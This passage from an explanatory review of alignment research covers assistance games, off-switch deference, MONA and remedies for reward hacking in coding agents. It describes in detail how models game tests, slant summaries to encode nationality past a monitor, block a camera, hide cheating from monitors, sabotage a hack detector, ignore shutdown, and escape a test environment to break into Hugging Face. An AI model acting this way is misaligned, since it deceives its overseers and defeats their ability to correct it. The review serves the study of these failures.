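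If the assistant could tell the person which code it had, the person could decide correctly every time and the average would be 2. But Garber and colleagues prove that allowing partial communication or giving the person more information can make the best assistant defer less often. Even so, better information never lowers the best achievable payoff.

### A building assistant with 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals

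Until recently, assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer. Laidlaw and colleagues built one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰. A person builds a house in a simplified version of Minecraft, a video game made of blocks, and an assistant helps without seeing the plan. Each space in an 11-by-10-by-10 grid holds either air or one of nine kinds of block. Both players gain a point for each correct placement or removal and lose a point for each incorrect one.

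Ordinary reinforcement learning did badly because the shared reward depends partly on what the person does, and even a sensible guess about the person's plan often loses a point. Early on, the assistant learned most clearly that building tends to be a mistake, so it built almost nothing. The best version rewarded the assistant only for its own blocks and helped a little. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this is no longer an assistance game and could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

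Their own algorithm, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the person's plan from choosing an action. It extends AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess by playing against itself. A network with a memory of the game so far outputs promising actions, the expected future reward, the likely block at each point of the finished house, and the person's likely next action. Training repeats three steps.

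1. Before each action, a search looks ahead through possible moves, as KataGo's does. It uses the network's predictions to fill in the person's moves and averages the reward over the houses the person might want.
2. The assistant plays many games this way with a simulated person.
3. The network then learns to match what the search chose, the reward that followed, the actual house and the person's actual moves.

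Simulating the person was difficult. Models trained only to maximise reward built much faster than people and predicted their actions poorly. Models that only copied recordings of five people predicted better but built too slowly. The best model combined copying with a search for reward.

The table shows how the assistants did on new houses. The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning used a simulated person who only copies, and the comparison with imitation used the combined model.

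| Simulated person | Assistant | Person's building actions | House completed | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying only | None | 200 | 70.8% | – |
| Copying only | Best ordinary reinforcement learning | 191 | 74.1% | 7.2% |
| Copying only | AssistanceZero | 158 | 79.8% | 27.0% |
| Combined | None | 245 | 90.0% | – |
| Combined | Imitation | 241 | 90.4% | 2.9% |
| Combined | AssistanceZero | 179 | 92.6% | 26.0% |

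The imitation assistant first learned to predict building actions from 10,000 simulated games and then to copy an experienced player helping someone. This resembles the first stages of training a chatbot. The assistant had only nine recorded games of expert help to copy, so more data might have narrowed the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with training on human feedback, because a rater can hardly judge whether one step left is more helpful than one step up. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether assistance games work better than training on human feedback, the method they are meant to replace.

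Sixteen people then built a house alone, with each of the two assistants, and with a human expert, in random order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, they gave the imitation assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and the human expert 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Several were impressed by how it learned from corrections, because when a player removed one or two wrong blocks, it removed the other wrong blocks.

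### Language models that decide when to ask

Laidlaw and colleagues also sketched a version for language models, in which messages are the actions, $\theta$ is a written description of a task, and other language models play the user and the judge. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, September 2026) applied the framework without training the model. Before each reply, its method, REVOIR, makes a calculation like the one about tea.

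1. A language model proposes several things the user might mean and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It suggests possible questions, simulates the user's answers, and estimates how much better the final result would be after each answer.
3. It subtracts the cost to the user of reading and answering the question.
4. It asks if that is worth more than acting now. If the user can correct a mistake afterwards, the value of acting includes that correction.

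The main test used simulated cooking tasks with hidden preferences, such as a preference for non-dairy milk. When REVOIR had examples of other users, it satisfied 56–59% of the preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions. Without the examples, it satisfied about 50%, roughly the same as an assistant that always asks, but asked one eleventh as many questions.

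In a separate test on ambiguous questions, REVOIR asked fewer questions when users could correct its answers. Ordinary reasoning didn't produce this kind of judgement about when to ask. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions at higher reasoning settings, apparently because it used the extra reasoning to work on its answer.

All the users were simulated. Human judges agreed with the simulated user about whether an answer was acceptable in 72 of 89 cases, which is encouraging but leaves room for systematic errors. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) shows how training can exploit such errors. Its simulated user revealed the next part of its hidden goal in response to any vague request for more information, so the agent earned high rewards by repeating vague questions. The researchers had to train the agent with a stricter user. An assistance game removes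 the incentive to fool a rater, but training can still exploit a poor model of the user.

Other researchers train part of the skill directly. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) trains a model to draft a reply, predict the user's response and revise the draft before sending it. The model reached 79.6% accuracy on a collaborative mathematics task, compared with 74.1% for ordinary reinforcement learning. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) trains one assistant with patient users and another with users who may stop answering at any time. The second assistant should learn to ask the most valuable questions first.

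Neither the Minecraft game nor REVOIR's tasks gave the assistant an off switch to disable. The case for deference still rests on small theoretical games, and the main objections concern those games' assumptions.

### Deference ends as the machine learns

In the off-switch example, call the expected gain from the good outcome $G$ (8) and the expected loss from the bad one $L$ (4). As long as acting has a positive value, waiting is better only if

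$$p<\frac{L}{G+L}.$$

That gives a limit on $p$ of one third. Now suppose the machine has watched people for years and puts the chance of the bad outcome at 1%. Then $G$ is 9.9 and $L$ is 0.2, and the limit falls to about 2%, so a person who errs 5% of the time could no longer stop the machine.

Researchers at MIRI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, raised this objection to Russell's group and call it the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with a machine whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour. The machine is uncertain only about the colour, so once it learns which one people prefer, it has no further reason to listen to them.

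Defenders reply that a machine that has really learned what people want should sometimes overrule their mistakes, as in the example of the car with the toddler. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues add that even a machine that knows people's preferences perfectly has a reason to defer to them, because they may know facts it lacks. On this view, the paperclip machine is dangerous because the rewards it considered never included the right one. The reply is sound, but it makes safety depend on the machine's starting assumptions.

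### Wrong starting assumptions

Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero, so if the machine assigns zero probability to the −20 outcome, it will treat every attempt to stop it as human error.

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a programming mistake with the same effect. A risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and a safe action is always worth 1. In 10% of cases, a sign error makes the machine calculate +54 instead of −50, so it takes the risky action whatever the person recommends. This does harm in 5% of cases, for an average loss of 2.5, which is more than the person can gain in all the others. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, since the faulty machine has no reason to obey it. Carey notes that a wrong prior could cause the same failure.

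Programming the machine to always obey the shutdown command makes the game worth 0.9 to the person, but the value becomes negative again if the machine can avoid situations where the command works. Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on something much simpler than a correct prior, such as one small component that engineers have verified. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also separates shutdown from the task, treating the command as an emergency stop whose value doesn't depend on what the machine is helping with.

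A prior can cause trouble even when it includes the truth. In an example from Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, a person and a robot take turns placing blocks to build one of two shapes. The shape the person wants needs the next block at the side. The other shape can have it at the side or on top. If the robot first gives the right shape probability $b$ and then sees the person place a block at the side, its new probability is

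$$\frac{b}{b+\tfrac12(1-b)}=\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b$ is below one third, the result is below one half, and the robot completes the wrong shape. Placing the block on top doesn't help either, because that fits only the wrong shape.

They have the robot assume that people choose actions partly to inform it. Someone who wanted the other shape would place the block on top to make that clear, so the robot can infer the right shape from a block at the side. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that this works in games where a single action can distinguish all the goals. Most real tasks don't meet this condition, but people can often say what they want, which the example doesn't allow.

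### Telling preferences from mistakes

All these methods infer what people want from what they do, but people make mistakes. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) describes a person by a reward $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's biases. An observer sees only the behaviour $\pi=p(R)$, and so cannot tell whether someone who lost a chess game wanted to win and played badly, or wanted to lose and chose moves to that end.

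More observation doesn't solve this, because for any behaviour and any reward there is some planner that connects them. Nor does a preference for simple explanations, which normally rescues inference from too many possibilities. Three explanations are always very simple:

- The person wants nothing, and the planner produces the behaviour regardless.
- The person is perfectly rational and wants to do exactly what they do.
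- The person is perfectly irrational and wants the opposite.

A realistic account of someone's values and biases is more complicated than any of these, and about as complicated as the same account with both the reward and the planner reversed. An observer therefore needs assumptions about which behaviour counts as a mistake, and can't get them from the behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann don't conclude that the task is hopeless. People often agree about when someone else is being irrational, so they must share some of the necessary assumptions, and designers could build these in. The off-switch game already assumes that people mostly choose what is good for them. REVOIR relies on a language model to interpret what users mean, and the model has presumably learned many such assumptions from human writing.

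The Minecraft researchers could avoid the problem because they assigned each player a house to build. They knew the reward, so they could see which blocks were mistakes and make a realistic model of how people err. Outside such experiments, nobody assigns people their goals, so someone has to decide which of a person's choices the machine should treat as errors.

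## Rewarding each step by a supervisor's approval

A supervisor, either a person or another model, can score each of an agent's actions, so developers don't have to infer what people want from how they behave. Scoring every step isn't enough alone, because ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the scores over the whole task. The agent can therefore gain by accepting a slightly lower score now if that makes much higher scores possible later.

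This makes multi-step reward hacking possible, in which an early action looks harmless or merely odd but sets up a later exploit. For example, a coding agent could write tests that are too easy, then broken code that passes them. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from single-step reward hacking, such as a chatbot flattering its user in one answer. They expect multi-step hacks to be harder to catch because there are many more sequences of actions than single actions, early actions can tamper with the checks on later ones, and a long sequence can lead to situations no supervisor has seen before.

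Developers usually correct the reward when they notice reward hacking, but this fails if nobody recognises the hack. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a training method designed for that case.

### Cutting the link to later reward

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. In state $s_i$, training favours the action $a_i$ with the highest value of

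$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

MONA replaces the sum over later steps with the supervisor's estimate of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task:

$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i).$$

Here $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval. The optimisation is myopic, or short-sighted, because nothing that happens later changes the credit for $a_i$. The approval is non-myopic because the supervisor thinks ahead when giving it.

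For a language model, this requires only a small change to ordinary training.

1. The agent works through the whole task as usual.
2. The training program cuts the record of the attempt into single steps.
3. It adds the supervisor's approval to the immediate reward for each step.
4. Reinforcement learning then treats each step as if it were a complete task.

The agent can still learn long plans, such as outlining a report before writing it, if the supervisor approves of each step.

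### Which step gets the credit

Suppose an agent first writes tests for a program and then writes the program. A supervisor grades the tests, and this grade counts a tenth as much as the share of those tests that the program passes. The scores are invented, and $\gamma=1$.

| | Trivial tests | Thorough tests |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for the tests | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Reward for the program | 1.00 | 0.70 |
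| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 1.06 | 0.79 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| Share of hidden, high-quality tests passed | 10% | 70% |

Ordinary training favours the trivial tests because they get credit for the program's easy success. Under MONA, that success counts only towards the step of writing the program, so the thorough tests score 0.03 higher. The supervisor only has to rate trivial tests slightly lower than thorough ones, without knowing that they lead to broken programs. To make ordinary training favour the thorough tests, the supervisor would have to lower the grade for trivial tests by more than 0.27.

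If the supervisor gave both sets of tests the same grade, MONA wouldn't train the agent to prefer either one. Filan (2025) raised this problem in *David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, an interview with one of the paper's authors. Lindner replied that the model grading the tests in the experiment was told to check only validity and correctness, but probably also graded thorough tests somewhat higher. The team didn't run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA's success in that experiment may therefore depend partly on the grader favoring thorough tests, although ordinary training used the same grader and still produced the hack.

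### Easy tests, slanted summaries and a blocked camera

The coding experiment followed this two-step design, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was already good at such problems, so Farquhar and colleagues told it to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement. After 300 to 400 training steps, the ordinary agent was writing narrower tests than the MONA agent. By about 500 steps, it was openly exploiting the reward. When asked to sort a list, it wrote a program that returned its input unchanged and repeated the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order. The MONA agent wrote a program that sorted the list.

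In the second experiment, the agent summarised a loan application, then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. A monitor penalised summaries that mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while comparing income with expenses gave the right answer 70% of the time. A right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1, so an agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

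The ordinary agent scored close to 1 and almost never triggered the monitor. It had learned to convey nationality through tone. For a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 and spent $61,113, the agent described a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only "Welsh" to "English", it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. Across many applications, switching the nationality sharply lowered the ordinary agent's score but didn't affect the MONA agent's.

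An accident suggests that the penalty did not teach the agent to hide what it was doing. In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the agent earned reward for mentioning nationality, but it still used the hidden signal. They think the original model was already reluctant to mention nationality, so training found the hidden signal first. Removing the monitor would therefore probably not have prevented the hack.

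The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid world in which an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 point per box, so it can score twice by first blocking the camera's view with a box. The true reward gives 1 point for the first box and subtracts 1 for the second. After training with a neural network policy, the ordinary agent blocked the camera and scored twice in 91.5% of attempts and behaved as intended in 7.7%. The MONA agent behaved as intended in 99.9%. The table shows the average points implied by these rates, excluding a small penalty for each move.

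| Experiment | Training | Observed reward | True performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Ordinary | Higher | Worse on hidden tests |
| Coding | MONA | Lower | Better on hidden tests |
| Loans | Ordinary | Close to 1 | Decisions depend on nationality |
| Loans | MONA | About 0.4 | Decisions don't depend on nationality |
| Camera | Ordinary | 1.91 | 0.08 |
| Camera | MONA | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A developer who compared only the observed rewards would choose the ordinary agent every time.

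Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA still works when its agents come across the hacks. In Camera Dropbox, they started MONA training with an agent that always blocked the camera. It unlearned the habit in about as many steps as a new agent needed to learn the task. The coding agents also tried the hack during MONA training but weren't rewarded for it.

These are small tasks that the researchers designed to produce hacking, and only the grid world had more than two steps. In another experiment, the researchers expected ordinary training to teach two agents to collude in a series of auctions, but the agents tried colluding and then went back to normal bidding. They also bid normally under MONA, so the experiment couldn't show whether MONA helps.

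### How far ahead the agent may look

Settings between MONA and ordinary training credit an action with the rewards of the next few steps and use approval for everything after that. In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied this horizon from one step, which is MONA, to the full 50. With perfect approval, one step was enough to produce the intended behaviour, and hacking appeared once the horizon was long enough to credit blocking the camera with the reward for the second box.

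With random errors added to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well. A fairly wide range of horizons, from about five to 15 steps as Lindner recalled, still avoided both failure and hacking. Random errors are an easy test, though, because a supervisor who consistently liked actions that happened to prepare a hack would do more harm. Lindner acknowledged that nobody knows how often that would happen.

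Even a perfect optimiser doesn't always do better with a longer horizon. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and the other gives −1, 10 and −100. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path, which is worth 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9 and takes the second, which is worth −91. An agent that looks three steps ahead takes the first again. Because of examples like this, the researchers could not prove that a short horizon rules out long hacks, since the first step of a hack might look good for unrelated reasons.

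### Approval that depends on results

A supervisor might seem likely to give better approval after seeing how the task turned out. But this can undo the method completely. If approval equals the expected sum of later rewards, then

$$r^{A}(s_i,a_i)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right],$$

and MONA's objective becomes the ordinary one. In the coding example, the trivial tests would get credit for the program's success again, this time through the approval.

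A less direct version also failed. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues had a frozen copy of the model make the decision from each summary, and used the resulting reward as approval for the summary. The agent couldn't coordinate with its later step, but it still learned to slant the summaries so that the frozen copy favoured Welsh applicants.

Approval in Camera Dropbox was also based on another policy's expected reward, but it was safe because that policy always stopped after one box, so blocking the camera didn't raise its expected reward. The frozen loan model, by contrast, responded to the slanted summaries even though it wasn't trained to. Approval based on how someone else would finish the task is therefore safe only if that person or model wouldn't complete the hack, even by accident.

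Farquhar and colleagues recommend that supervisors usually predict an action's value without seeing what the agent does next. Supervisors can spend a long time on research or ask the agent to explain itself. A more powerful forecaster, such as a prediction market, is riskier. Traders might notice the slanted loan summaries and correctly forecast a high reward, which would raise the approval without anyone telling the supervisor why. Filan and Lindner agreed that a supervisor is dangerous if they can foresee that a plan will score well but not that it will do so by cheating.

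### The 2026 reproduction

The Camera Dropbox experiments computed approval from a policy that already encoded the right behaviour, which no real supervisor would have. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, March 2026) replaced this with approval learned from examples. One classifier predicted the probability that an action belonged to intended behaviour, another predicted the probability that it belonged to hacking, and the approval was the first probability minus the second.

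| | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, original data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval, original data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data the original team released, so they confirm its figures but aren't an independent repetition of the training. The third row is weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because, as Heath also points out, an agent that usually fails at the task has little chance to hack it. The run had 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and most settings had only one run. Longer training might produce a competent agent or bring the hacking back.

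The classifiers also needed examples of hacking to learn from. MONA is meant for cases where the supervisor can't recognise the hack, and such a supervisor couldn't have labelled those examples.

### What remains exploitable, and what it costs

MONA removes the reward for preparing a later exploit but not the reward for cheating within a single step. In the coding task, agents sometimes wrote programs that listed each test input with its expected answer, and the researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long programs. An agent also still earns reward by making its current step look better to the supervisor than it is.

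The length of a step therefore matters a great deal. Lindner suggests making each step as long as possible without giving the agent enough time to cause a catastrophe or set up a plan that people couldn't undo. For a weak agent, this might be an hour of work. For a much more capable one, even a short step could be too long, and nobody has a reliable way to find the limit.

The most basic drawback is that the agent won't learn good plans if its supervisor can't see that they are good. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of move 37 in the second game between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later considered it brilliant. An agent trained with MONA would probably not have learned it, because few supervisors would have approved. Filan thinks this example overstates the drawback, since Lee and the commentators took the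 move seriously once they saw it. To test the drawback directly, he proposed training a Go program on a strong amateur's approval and measuring how far it surpassed the amateur.

There is some reason to expect a MONA agent to surpass its supervisor. People can often recognise a better idea than they could have had themselves, as Lindner says he does when he reviews students' research proposals. The paper also proves that if approval equals the reward an expert would expect to earn after each action, a perfectly optimised MONA agent earns at least as much as the expert. This result applies to the observed reward, so it is good news only if the expert wouldn't exploit that reward.

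Approving every step also takes more work. A task with 200 steps needs 200 judgements, where ordinary training might need only one check at the end. MONA saves some computation by ignoring later rewards, but Lindner expects the extra work of approval to outweigh this saving. A model trained to imitate the supervisor would reduce the work, but the agent could then overoptimise against that model. In *ScalePRM* (2025), for example, agents that were scored on the share of correct steps split simple operations into needless extra steps.

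The alternative, training against a monitor, can teach an agent to evade the monitor. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an agent that is told to make money and discovers that it can send ransomware. If a scanner catches the malicious code, ordinary training might teach the agent to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. MONA rewards compression only if the supervisor sees a reason to approve of it.

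### Use outside the laboratory

No one seems to have publicly reported training a frontier agent with MONA on long tasks. Its designers advised against using it on the systems of early 2025, whose hacks people could still notice and correct. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah described it as a method for much more capable systems. In the comments, the team added that there was little serious reward hacking at the time and that its core members had moved on to other work.

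That assessment is now out of date, since *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) documents exploits by many frontier models in multi-step tasks. Wang and colleagues include MONA in their 2026 survey of remedies for agents, but that isn't evidence that anyone uses it.

A method closely related to MONA is already widely used. Lindner describes ordinary training on human feedback as "kind of MONA already", because it usually rewards a chatbot for one answer at a time, according to how good the answer seems. This gives the chatbot no reward for using one answer to set up a later one. With agents that work for hours, however, developers can easily reward the final result, such as code that passes its tests. Using MONA for these agents would mean giving up some of that reward and paying for a supervisor to evaluate every stage.

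## Coding models that cheat their tests, and three training remedies

A coding model that is rewarded for passing tests can earn the reward by tampering with them. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) reproduced this problem on a small scale to compare ways of preventing it. They trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on programming problems. An answer earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests. But the answer could redefine the function that ran the tests, so that wrong code passed. MONA wouldn't help here, because the model cheats within a single answer.

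Nobody told the model about this loophole or showed it examples of cheating. Wong and colleagues ran each experiment ten times, shuffling the problems each time. They counted a run as cheating once tampered answers outnumbered correct ones or the model had nearly stopped giving correct answers. Without a countermeasure, all ten runs ended in cheating.

An incident in July 2026 showed how far agents may go to influence a score. OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to test how well its agents could exploit software flaws when they escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?*, Gans and Holden (2026) summarise the investigation that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research published in August. Many of the agents had already obtained the answers by unauthorised means.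 They kept attacking, largely to learn how the scorer worked, because they expected it to check how they had got the answers, though OpenAI's grader made no such check.

*Fixed or just hidden?* (Hochberg, 2026) reports that about 700 agents joined the attack. The benchmark had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The unsolved tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed with each other, and the agents may have seen no hope of solving them honestly. The incident shows that the agents could act on guesses about a grader, but not whether penalties in earlier training had taught them to hide anything.

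### A penalty when a monitor flags cheating

An obvious remedy is to check each answer with a monitor and subtract points when it flags cheating. Wong and colleagues first tried idealised monitors, made by randomly flipping some of the true labels. The monitors' mistakes therefore followed no pattern that a model could learn.

In one example, the monitor is right 90% of the time and the penalty is 3 points. The model solves about 35% of problems honestly at the stage when cheating usually becomes dominant.

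- Cheating earns 3.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.8 points on average.
- An honest attempt earns 0.5 + 0.35 × 3 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.25 points, including the penalties for false alarms.

Honesty therefore pays better. If the monitor's accuracy is $a$ and the model solves a share $s$ of the problems, the same sum favours honest attempts when

$$a>1-\frac{s}{2}.$$

The monitor must be more than 82.5% accurate at $s$ = 35% and more than 75% accurate at $s$ = 50%. An idealised monitor with 70% accuracy meets neither threshold, yet it did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was the same or higher.

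The real monitors were a judge, which was another language model, and a probe, a small classifier that reads the trained model's internal signals. With either monitor, most runs still ended in cheating, because the monitor's mistakes followed patterns and the models learned to evade it. The original judge's accuracy fell by 43%, and the accuracy of three other judges that had played no part in the training fell by 30–34%. A monitor's accuracy on a fixed set of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work in training, much as a classifier's accuracy under old attacks is a poor guide to its accuracy under new ones.

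More capable judges held up better. With one, the model solved 19.4% of the test problems honestly after training, compared with 12.7% under the standard judge. Easier training problems also made cheating less common. When the model initially answered 49% of them correctly instead of 20%, only 60% of unmonitored runs ended in cheating, and the cheating began about 70 steps later. The sum above can't explain this, since cheating always earns more reward without a monitor. Wong and colleagues think that when honest successes are frequent, training can reinforce them before the model finds the loophole.

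They combined these lessons in two other tasks. In one, a medical chatbot could earn half marks by agreeing with a patient's wrong guess. Better-designed monitors reduced this flattery to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of accuracy. In the other, the model wrote biographies and could score well by inventing details. The improved judge reduced this by 86.2 percentage points, but the improved probe by only 9. All the experiments used one small model that answered without a chain of thought, and larger models may be harder to monitor.

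### Why a larger penalty may change little

*TAP* (2026) explains why a harsher penalty can fail to make up for a weak monitor in GRPO, the training method that Wong and colleagues also used. For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in their case. Training subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and the rest less likely.

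Suppose 15 of 16 answers earn 1 point each and the other gets a penalty. Its standardised score is −3.87 whether the penalty is one point or a hundred, because the standard deviation grows with the penalty. The penalty has no effect in groups where the monitor flags nothing. *TAP* tested this on agents that should check for danger before they act. Even with negative rewards four or eight times as large, most episodes in risky situations ended in a violation.

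The size of the penalty can matter when the rewards in a group vary for other reasons. Wong and colleagues found that weak penalties failed to stop the cheating and that stronger ones suppressed it more often. But with their strongest penalty, which was scaled to the monitor's score, the model ended up giving almost only wrong answers in 40% of runs.

### When undetected violations pay

An agent can also make a penalty useless by getting caught less often. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyses agents that earn reward for completing a mission and lose some when an imperfect monitor detects a safety violation. Suppose success earns 1 point and getting caught loses 2, and that honest work succeeds 30% of the time while breaking a rule succeeds 90% of the time. At a detection rate of 20%, breaking the rule earns 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5 points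 on average, more than the 0.3 for honest work. At 40% it earns only 0.1, but the agent can make breaking the rule the better option again by learning to get caught less often.

Baum argues that such training can reward an agent for treating safety rules as obstacles to get around instead of as evidence of what the developers want. More training could then make the agent less safe. Separate alignment training may not correct this if the agent can tell the two kinds of training apart, since it can learn to respect the rules only during alignment training. This argument is based on what training rewards, and experiments are needed to find out how often real training has these effects.

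Hochberg adds the agent's estimate of whether it can do the task. In his model, an agent can work honestly, cheat openly, cheat in a hidden way, or report that the task is impossible. The table uses invented values. A success adds 1 to the agent's payoff, honest work subtracts 0.2, cheating subtracts 0.05, and hiding the cheating subtracts another 0.05. The monitor catches 90% of open cheating and 30% of hidden cheating.

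| | No countermeasure | No reward if caught | No reward for any cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest work, solvable task | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Honest work, impossible task | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Open cheating | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hidden cheating | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.10 |

When cheats lose their reward only if caught, the agent works honestly on tasks it can identify as solvable and cheats in a hidden way on tasks it can identify as impossible. If it assigns probability $w$ to a task being impossible, honest work has an expected reward of $0.8(1-w)$, and hidden cheating has a higher one when $w$ exceeds 25%. The number of flags falls whether the agent works honestly or hides its cheating, so the developer may think the penalty has worked.

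The last column shows that hidden cheating loses all its advantage when the developer repairs the tests so that cheating earns nothing, but developers can only repair the flaws they know about. They can also reward an agent for reporting that a task is impossible. In this example, a report has to be worth more than 0.60, and the developer has to check some reports so that the agent doesn't give up on solvable tasks. With a reward of 0.80, checking one report in three makes reporting better than hidden cheating wherever hidden cheating would have beaten honest work. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI announced graders that reward a model for identifying a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely.

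The timing of the reward for reports may also matter. Hochberg simulated a small network that shares its parameters across tasks. When he introduced this reward together with the penalty, hidden cheating persisted in about half of the runs with one optimiser and in all runs with another. It rarely persisted when he rewarded reports from the start.

The available data don't support a general case against penalties. Hochberg reanalysed 295 published training runs of two models, with 8 and 12 billion parameters. Each model earned reward for passing one visible test per problem, while the researchers kept further tests hidden. A gap of more than 30 percentage points between the pass rates on visible and hidden tests suggests that a model had learned to satisfy only the visible test.

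| Penalty strength | Runs with a gap above 30 points |
|---|---|
| None | 21 of 29 (72%) |
| 1 | 46 of 86 (53%) |
| 3 | 31 of 90 (34%) |
| 10 | 13 of 90 (14%) |

Stronger penalties were associated with less cheating, and a strong KL penalty also helped. But the monitor's score was unreliable for individual runs. Of the 266 runs with a penalty, 119 ended with a low cheating score. A developer who relied on that score would have accepted all 119, though 75 of them still had a gap of more than 10 points.

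### Permission to cheat

Some researchers worry less about the cheating itself than about emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one narrow fault also starts to misbehave in other ways. Hochberg recounts an Anthropic study in which models learned to cheat in coding environments that the company had used to train Claude. When the researchers asked the main model to write a detector for reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the detector in 12% of trials. Ordinary safety training fixed the models' behaviour in chats but not in longer tasks.

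Inoculation prompting is meant to stop the spread by permitting the cheating during training. Two 2025 papers, both called *Inoculation Prompting*, introduced the method, one by Wichers and colleagues and the other by Tan and colleagues. It has three steps.

1. Add an instruction to the training prompts that permits or requests the bad behaviour, such as "Your only goal is to pass the tests".
2. Train the model as usual.
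3. Leave the instruction out when people use the model.

One explanation is that a model cheating with permission is following instructions, so training doesn't reinforce disobedience. Another is that the instruction already makes cheating likely, so training has less to change. In a simplified case with only two possible answers, ordinary fine-tuning pushes the model toward the answer in the training data in proportion to $1-p$, where $p$ is the model's current probability of giving that answer. If the model would cheat 5% of the time without the instruction and 90% of the time with it, the instruction reduces $1-p$ from 0.95 to 0.10.

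Inoculation works well when a model imitates a fixed set of examples. In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) fine-tuned a 27-billion-parameter model on programming examples whose answers were hard-coded to pass the tests. Without inoculation, the model hard-coded its answers to 96.3% of new problems. A version of inoculation that also mixed in honest examples reduced this to 4.9%.

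Reinforcement learning is harder, because the model produces its own training examples and permission can make it cheat sooner. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, tested this with Countdown-Code, a puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers, using each once, to reach a target. The model returns its solution and a copy of the test, and earns full reward if the solution passes that copy. Inoculation prompting reduced cheating on Qwen3-8B but didn't eliminate it. Africa and Holmes, citing other research, also describe the protection in reinforcement learning as partial.

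A model that keeps cheating may still be safer in other ways. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. They then tested for wider misconduct, for example by giving the model a chance to blackmail someone or frame a colleague. Models that had learned to cheat without permission misbehaved more than before, while those that had learned to cheat with permission misbehaved about as much as models that had never learned to cheat.

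However, another 2026 replication of Anthropic's work, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from inoculation on the models they tested, according to Jose and Stastny. The two groups used different training environments, so the benefit may depend on the model, the task or both.

Jose and Stastny also tried giving the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as useful to developers, then let it learn to cheat without an inoculation prompt. The model spoke more favourably of reward hacking, even in debates, but ended up more misaligned. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a misalignment scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without the documents.

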